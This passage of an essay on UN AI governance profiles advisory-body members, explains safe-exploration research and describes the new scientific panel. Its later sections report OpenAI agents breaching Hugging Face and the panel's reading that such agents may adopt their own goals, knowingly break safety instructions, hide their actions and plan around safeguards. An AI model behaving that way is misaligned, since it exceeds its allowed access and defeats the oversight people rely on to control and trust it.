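Dietterich counts a system as rogue if it does something harmful that its operators can't stop in time, even if it doesn't hate anyone or want power. By that undemanding definition, generative AI has already gone rogue, and Hall was wrong. But Hall was talking about a threat to humanity's existence, and these incidents came nowhere near that. The internet access was limited, and OpenAI was able to halt its training. The incidents also don't show that the models had lasting aims of their own or could have survived for long outside the company's computers.

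Hall could also reply that agents like these are the future technology she had allowed for, but she never said where generative AI ends and that technology begins. OpenAI's agents are built on descendants of the model behind ChatGPT, with added training and access to tools, and no obvious line separates them from that model. If her claim covers only models that haven't escaped yet, it offers little reassurance.

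There's better evidence for her view that AI isn't clever enough to take over. Anthropic had said that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI systems, examined this claim in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

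So Hall was probably right about the models of mid-2026, and for roughly the reason she gave, but that reason won't last. Companies are working to make their models more capable, and if the risk is low because the models are weak, it will rise unless safeguards and training improve fast enough to compensate. METR also wasn't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This is awkward for the assurance industry Hall wants, because testers can only certify what somebody knows how to measure. The review covers one company's models at one date, so it isn't direct evidence about OpenAI's models or anything built since.

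Her charge of hype has held up less well. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September set off what Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) called an online panic. Afterwards, another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried and that many developers "desperately want to slow down", as quoted in Holyrood's *Researchers warn AI could kill us all*. Even sincere fears can be mistaken, and companies can still exploit them for marketing.

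Paul Christiano's change of mind is probably more damaging to the idea that we still have time, because he had held something close to Hall's view. Christiano, a leading safety researcher, had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. In September 2026 he said that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, Semafor reported, though this is only one expert's judgement.

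Relying on the AI Security Institute also has a practical problem, because the institute can't test a model it doesn't have. Anthropic withheld its latest model from the institute, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Holyrood. That same month, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was telling other countries to "harden and build defenses" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*).

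### Dignum and responsible AI

Virginia Dignum began her career in consultancy and software development. Her doctoral thesis, finished at Utrecht in 2004, was about how to organise software agents (programs that act on their own) so that they work towards a shared purpose. She moved to Umeå in 2018.

Virginia Dignum is closely linked with "responsible AI". Her 2019 book *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* bases the idea on three principles: accountability, responsibility and transparency. If a bank's AI system refuses someone a loan, accountability means that the applicant can get an explanation and a justification for the refusal. Responsibility means that particular people and institutions, such as the developers and the bank, answer for building and using the system. Transparency means that others can inspect how the system works and where its data came from. Dignum treats AI systems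 as artefacts made by people, so nobody can shift the blame to the system.

She applied the same thinking to the whole field when she joined the advisory body in October 2023. In a press release from ALLAI (2023), a Dutch organisation she co-founded to promote responsible AI, she compared AI to a car without brakes, driven by someone without a licence on a road with no signs or traffic lights. Fixing the brakes would still leave an unqualified driver and missing rules. She also said she wanted the UN to tie together existing regional efforts. The dialogue, exchange and networks in the final report broadly fit that aim, but many other people wanted the same thing. Her attendance at the Royal Society workshop is one of the few public records of her work on the body.

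In the same statement she asked for a balanced debate, "without fear mongering or extreme down-playing". She said this seven months after the open letter calling for a pause in AI development and five months after the statement on extinction. She named neither, but "fear mongering" probably refers partly to them. This does not necessarily mean she opposed a pause, since the comparison to a car without brakes is a fairly good argument for one.

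Her refusal to take either side was less common than it sounds. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the quarrel over the pause letter as the start of a conflict about identity between people most concerned about AI's existing effects on society and those most concerned about what powerful AI might do later.

### "The AI Paradox"

Princeton University Press published Dignum's latest book, *The AI paradox*, on 17 February 2026. Dignum (2026) argues that the more AI can do, the more it brings out what is irreplaceable in people, such as creativity, empathy and moral reasoning. Each chapter discusses a paradox, on subjects including justice, regulation, power and superintelligence. Kirkus Reviews called the book a "reassuring counterpoint" to the fear that AI will overwhelm society. In a blurb reprinted by the Norwegian bookseller Akademika (2026), Hall called it a "clear-eyed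 guide". A reviewer on a popular-science blog found the ideas important but thought the prose read like a government report.

This is weak reassurance, because a machine doesn't need any of these human qualities to be dangerous. It needs to be good at getting things done, including things that people are trying to prevent. A system that could run a laboratory or break into a power grid would be more frightening if it had no empathy or moral judgement. Dignum may be completely right about what makes people special, but that wouldn't change the risk of extinction.

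She gave a better answer in an interview with the Carnegie Council, an American institute for ethics in international affairs, where she rejected the idea that AI is an unstoppable force. She argued that people decide what technology to build and who will benefit from it. On this view, somebody would have to choose to build a machine that could escape human control, and other people could stop them. People who fear extinction or campaign for a pause can accept all of this.

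Dignum has to explain why people who want to stop so often don't. If Marks is right, many developers keep going even though they would like to slow down, presumably because they expect their rivals to continue. Each company decides only for itself. OpenAI's pause in September is some evidence for Dignum, since it shows that a leading company can stop training its best models when it wants to, but it lasted 11 days and applied to one company. A longer pause would require an agreement among competitors and probably among governments, with some way of checking that everyone keeps to it.

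## Andreas Krause, Petri Myllymäki and the scientific panel

Andreas Krause and Petri Myllymäki do technical research on machine learning and have said much less publicly about AI policy than the other four. Both are fellows of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. When they joined the advisory body, ELLIS (2023) announced that they would help build "a global scientific consensus on the risks, challenges and opportunities of AI".

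### What the two have said

Krause made his clearest comments on AI risk before his appointment. In ETH News' *A development freeze would jeopardise transparency*, he responded to the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. He doubted that anyone could enforce a pause, given the commercial and strategic interests. He said developers might continue in secret, which would make it almost impossible for outsiders to learn what data the models were trained on and what flaws they had.

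A ban that nobody enforced would do real harm by making research more secretive. But Krause also said there were already signs of research becoming less open, and that was happening without a pause. If a pause included inspections, outsiders might learn more than they know now.

He thought misinformation was a risk to take seriously, but called the idea of machines taking over the world "science fiction". He was annoyed that people mixed the two, because this made informed discussion difficult. He didn't explain in the interview why he considered a takeover science fiction. He has said little publicly about the advisory body's work, so it's unclear whether serving on it for a year changed his mind.

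Myllymäki has worked on AI for over 30 years, according to the University of Helsinki's *Petri Myllymäki, Ph.D., Docent of Computer Science*. He specialises in machine learning, including regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely.

Myllymäki, vice-director of the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), discussed the final report in the center's 2024 interview *Even the digital world needs rules*. His main concern was an "AI divide" between countries. Only seven of the UN's 193 member states belonged to all of the large AI governance initiatives, and 119 belonged to none, so he considered the UN the natural place to include everyone. He supported the EU's digital laws and hoped they wouldn't harm innovation.

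Myllymäki also gave a rare account of the members' meetings. He said much of the discussion was about human rights, respect for law and cultural values, and that he hadn't known before that there was a human right to culture. He thought it legitimate to worry that Californian companies might not respect these. He proposed that small countries like Finland build AI services in their own languages, using methods that need less data and energy. He didn't mention extinction or loss of control, but the interview was about the UN report, which hardly mentions them either.

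### Safe exploration

Krause's research uses "safety" in a much narrower sense than the UN reports do. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015), which Krause co-wrote, studies how a system can search for the best option by trial and error without ever trying a harmful one. One example is electrical stimulation of the spinal cord after an injury, where a bad setting can be painful and set back recovery.

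Suppose a doctor can set a stimulator to different strengths, scores the muscle's response from 0 to 100, and won't accept a true score below 50. The doctor already knows that setting 3 is safe. After a few trials, the system is confident that setting 3 scores between 62 and 78. If moving up or down by one setting never changes the score by more than 5, setting 4 must score at least 57 and setting 5 at least 52, so the system may try both. Setting 6 could score as little as 47, so the system doesn't try it.

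The system tries setting 5 next and finds that it scores between 60 and 72. Now setting 6 must score at least 55 and setting 7 at least 50. The safe region has grown by two settings that nobody has tested. In symbols, the system certifies a new setting x′ if

ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

for some setting x that it has already certified. Here ℓ(x) is the lowest plausible score for x, L is the largest possible change per step, d is the distance between the two settings, and h is the threshold. In a simpler variant, the system estimates a range for the untried setting directly and tries it if the bottom of the range clears the threshold. Either way, it picks the certified setting it is least sure about, as long as that setting might turn out to be the best or might help to certify others.

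Sui and colleagues proved that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the system never tries an unsafe setting. If the doctor chooses δ = 0.05, the chance of one or more unsafe trials in the whole run is at most 5%. The system also finds a nearly optimal setting among those it can reach safely, but it may miss the best one overall. If setting 20 is the best but settings 8 to 12 all score below 50, the system will never reach setting 20.

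The proof depends on its assumptions. Suppose setting 5 scores 66 and the score can fall by 20 between settings 5 and 6, more than the system assumes. Setting 6 could then score 46, but the system would consider it safe because it calculated a minimum of 55. The doctor must also be right that the first setting is safe, and the ranges are valid only if random measurement errors are limited and the unknown function isn't too irregular.

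Sui and colleagues tested the method on film ratings and on data from 351 spinal stimulations in injured rats. An ordinary search algorithm soon chose options below the threshold, while theirs explored much of the safe region and rarely chose an unsafe option. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), Krause and other researchers built on the method to tune the controllers of small flying robots.

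Later researchers found that the guarantee often does not hold in practice. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, reported that, as far as they knew, every earlier implementation had replaced the proven ranges with a rule of thumb, usually two standard deviations either side of the estimate. Even the proven ranges require a limit on how irregular the function is, which engineers cannot reliably work out from what they normally know. In simulations, a wrong limit led to significant safety violations. Fiedler and colleagues proposed a version that needs only limits on the function's rate of change and on measurement error, which engineers can sometimes get from physics. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the irregularity from data and proves safety for the resulting method.

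This kind of safety suits a drone or a stimulator, where harm can be measured as a number and similar settings have similar effects. It's much harder to apply to an AI agent with internet access, because nobody has a single score for everything such an agent might damage, and a small change in its instructions can lead to very different behaviour. We can't infer from this what Krause thinks about the risks from such agents.

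### From the proposal to a panel

The scientific panel was the recommendation closest to the two researchers' expertise. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wanted the panel to publish a yearly survey, quarterly research digests and reports on new dangers. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, member states agreed to create a panel. The General Assembly set it up on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, which also created the policy dialogue.

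The UN opened applications that October and attracted more than 2,600 candidates. Guterres proposed 40 of them on 4 February 2026, and their three-year term began on 12 February, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The Assembly had passed the resolution by consensus, but the United States requested a vote on the appointments. The Assembly approved them 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States called the panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

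*Panel Members*, the official list of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, includes none of the six academics. Two of Krause's colleagues at ETH Zurich, Mennatallah El-Assady and Bernhard Schölkopf, are on the panel. They are among four members with ties to ELLIS (ELLIS, 2026), which had fewer people on the advisory body. The panel also includes employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and Russia's Sberbank. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

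Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that bodies like the panel need both scientists free from political influence and governments that regard their work as legitimate, and that they decline if they lose that balance. Amandeep Gill's office, now called the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, coordinates the panel's secretariat, but the UN doesn't review or approve the findings. This protects the scientists' independence but doesn't help gain the support of the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

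### The panel's first findings

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, in about three months and released it on 1 July 2026. The report's main warning is that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to act but may be too late once the evidence is clear. The advisory body's members had raised the same objection to their own plan to wait for signs of danger before building an agency.

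Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argued that the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train the systems. He thought governments would copy this omission into their policies. He praised one passage, in which the panel traced harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. Dignum, who insists that AI systems are artefacts that people must answer for, would presumably share his concern about the definition.

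One could also object that the panel neglects highly capable general AI, systems that can do a very wide range of intellectual work. The report covers seven areas, from economics to culture and child safety, and none is specifically about such systems. Of the 40 short biographies on the panel's website, only two mention AI safety or alignment, those of Qinghua Lu of Australia's national science agency and Maximilian Nickel of Meta. But this is a crude measure, since it misses Bengio, one of the best-known scientists working on the subject. When the report came out, he said science can't currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

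The panel's next publication, a brief released on 21 September about the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, answers the objection better. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), Bengio named three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. He said all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

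The panel offered two interpretations of the incident. The simpler one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity, which better practice could fix. The more serious one is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. If that's right, better security may not be enough, because a capable agent could understand the safeguards and plan around them. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

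The brief is evidence that the panel doesn't ignore the most capable systems, though one brief doesn't settle how much of its work will concern them. It came out within months of the incident, which partly answers the doubt raised at the Royal Society workshop about whether a panel modelled on the climate one could keep up. It is close to the extra warnings that the advisory body had proposed. The panel's own summary of its mandate mentions annual reports and thematic briefs, but not the quarterly digests.

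Under its mandate, the panel may inform policy but not prescribe it, so its members can warn that safeguards are failing but can't tell governments what to do. The mandate also covers only non-military AI. The panel therefore can't assess weapons, the subject on which the advisory body whose work led to the panel took its firmest position.

### The first Global Dialogue

The policy dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, as the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a commentary by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!. The advisory body had wanted two meetings a year, but the next is due in May 2027 in New York, where the panel will present its next annual report.

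Governments disagreed about human rights, the subject that Myllymäki said had taken up much of the advisory body's time. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The joint statement by China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, didn't mention human rights, and neither did Japan's. The scholars also found that governments had offered very little on where they might work together to keep AI from endangering peace and security, but saw more hope of commitments on access to AI, which came up repeatedly.

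### Shared compute and the remaining recommendations

The advisory body's members had thought about access mainly in terms of compute, data and skills. They suggested a "distributed CERN" for compute, in which countries would link many centres instead of building one big laboratory. They also pointed to the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), which the Swiss foreign ministry launched with several partners in January 2024.

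ICAIN matches research projects in developing countries with supercomputers and AI experts. Its founders included the operators of two of the world's most powerful machines, Alps in Switzerland and LUMI in Finland, according to ELLIS's *Rebalancing the global AI landscape* (2024). The first projects covered weather prediction for African farming, spotting plant diseases with a smartphone, and language models for humanitarian work. The Red Cross wanted to use the language models to analyse its field notes without giving up control of sensitive data, according to SWI swissinfo.ch's *How a Swiss-led global network fosters greater access to AI*. *ICAIN*, published by CSC, the Finnish computing centre that helped found the network, gave early 2025 as the target for full operation.

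These projects are useful, but they share time on existing computers. They do little about the gap the Swiss ministry itself described, in which only a handful of companies can develop large-scale models. Independent researchers who wanted to study the dangers of the most advanced models would still need those companies to give them access.

ETH Zurich and ELLIS are both founding members of ICAIN. Cyber Valley's *Launch of an international computation and AI network of excellence initiative* (2024) lists Krause as a speaker at the launch for the ETH AI Center. He was a member of the advisory body at the time, and its final report praised the network eight months later. Myllymäki has a looser connection through ELLIS, where he has been director of external relations. This doesn't show that either of them suggested the passage, and ICAIN is hardly a commercial venture, but a rule on declaring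 interests would have made such ties public.

The other recommendations have advanced less visibly than the panel and the dialogue. In the Global Digital Compact, member states asked the Secretary-General for options for voluntary funding of AI capacity-building, taking the proposed global fund into account. They also asked an existing UN commission to set up a working group on data governance, which is much less than a global data framework. Resolution 79/325 didn't create the fund, the standards exchange, the capacity network or the data framework, and it's unclear how far any of them had progressed by the end of 2026 in the form the advisory body proposed. Gill's office supports the panel, which is part of the work intended for the AI office.
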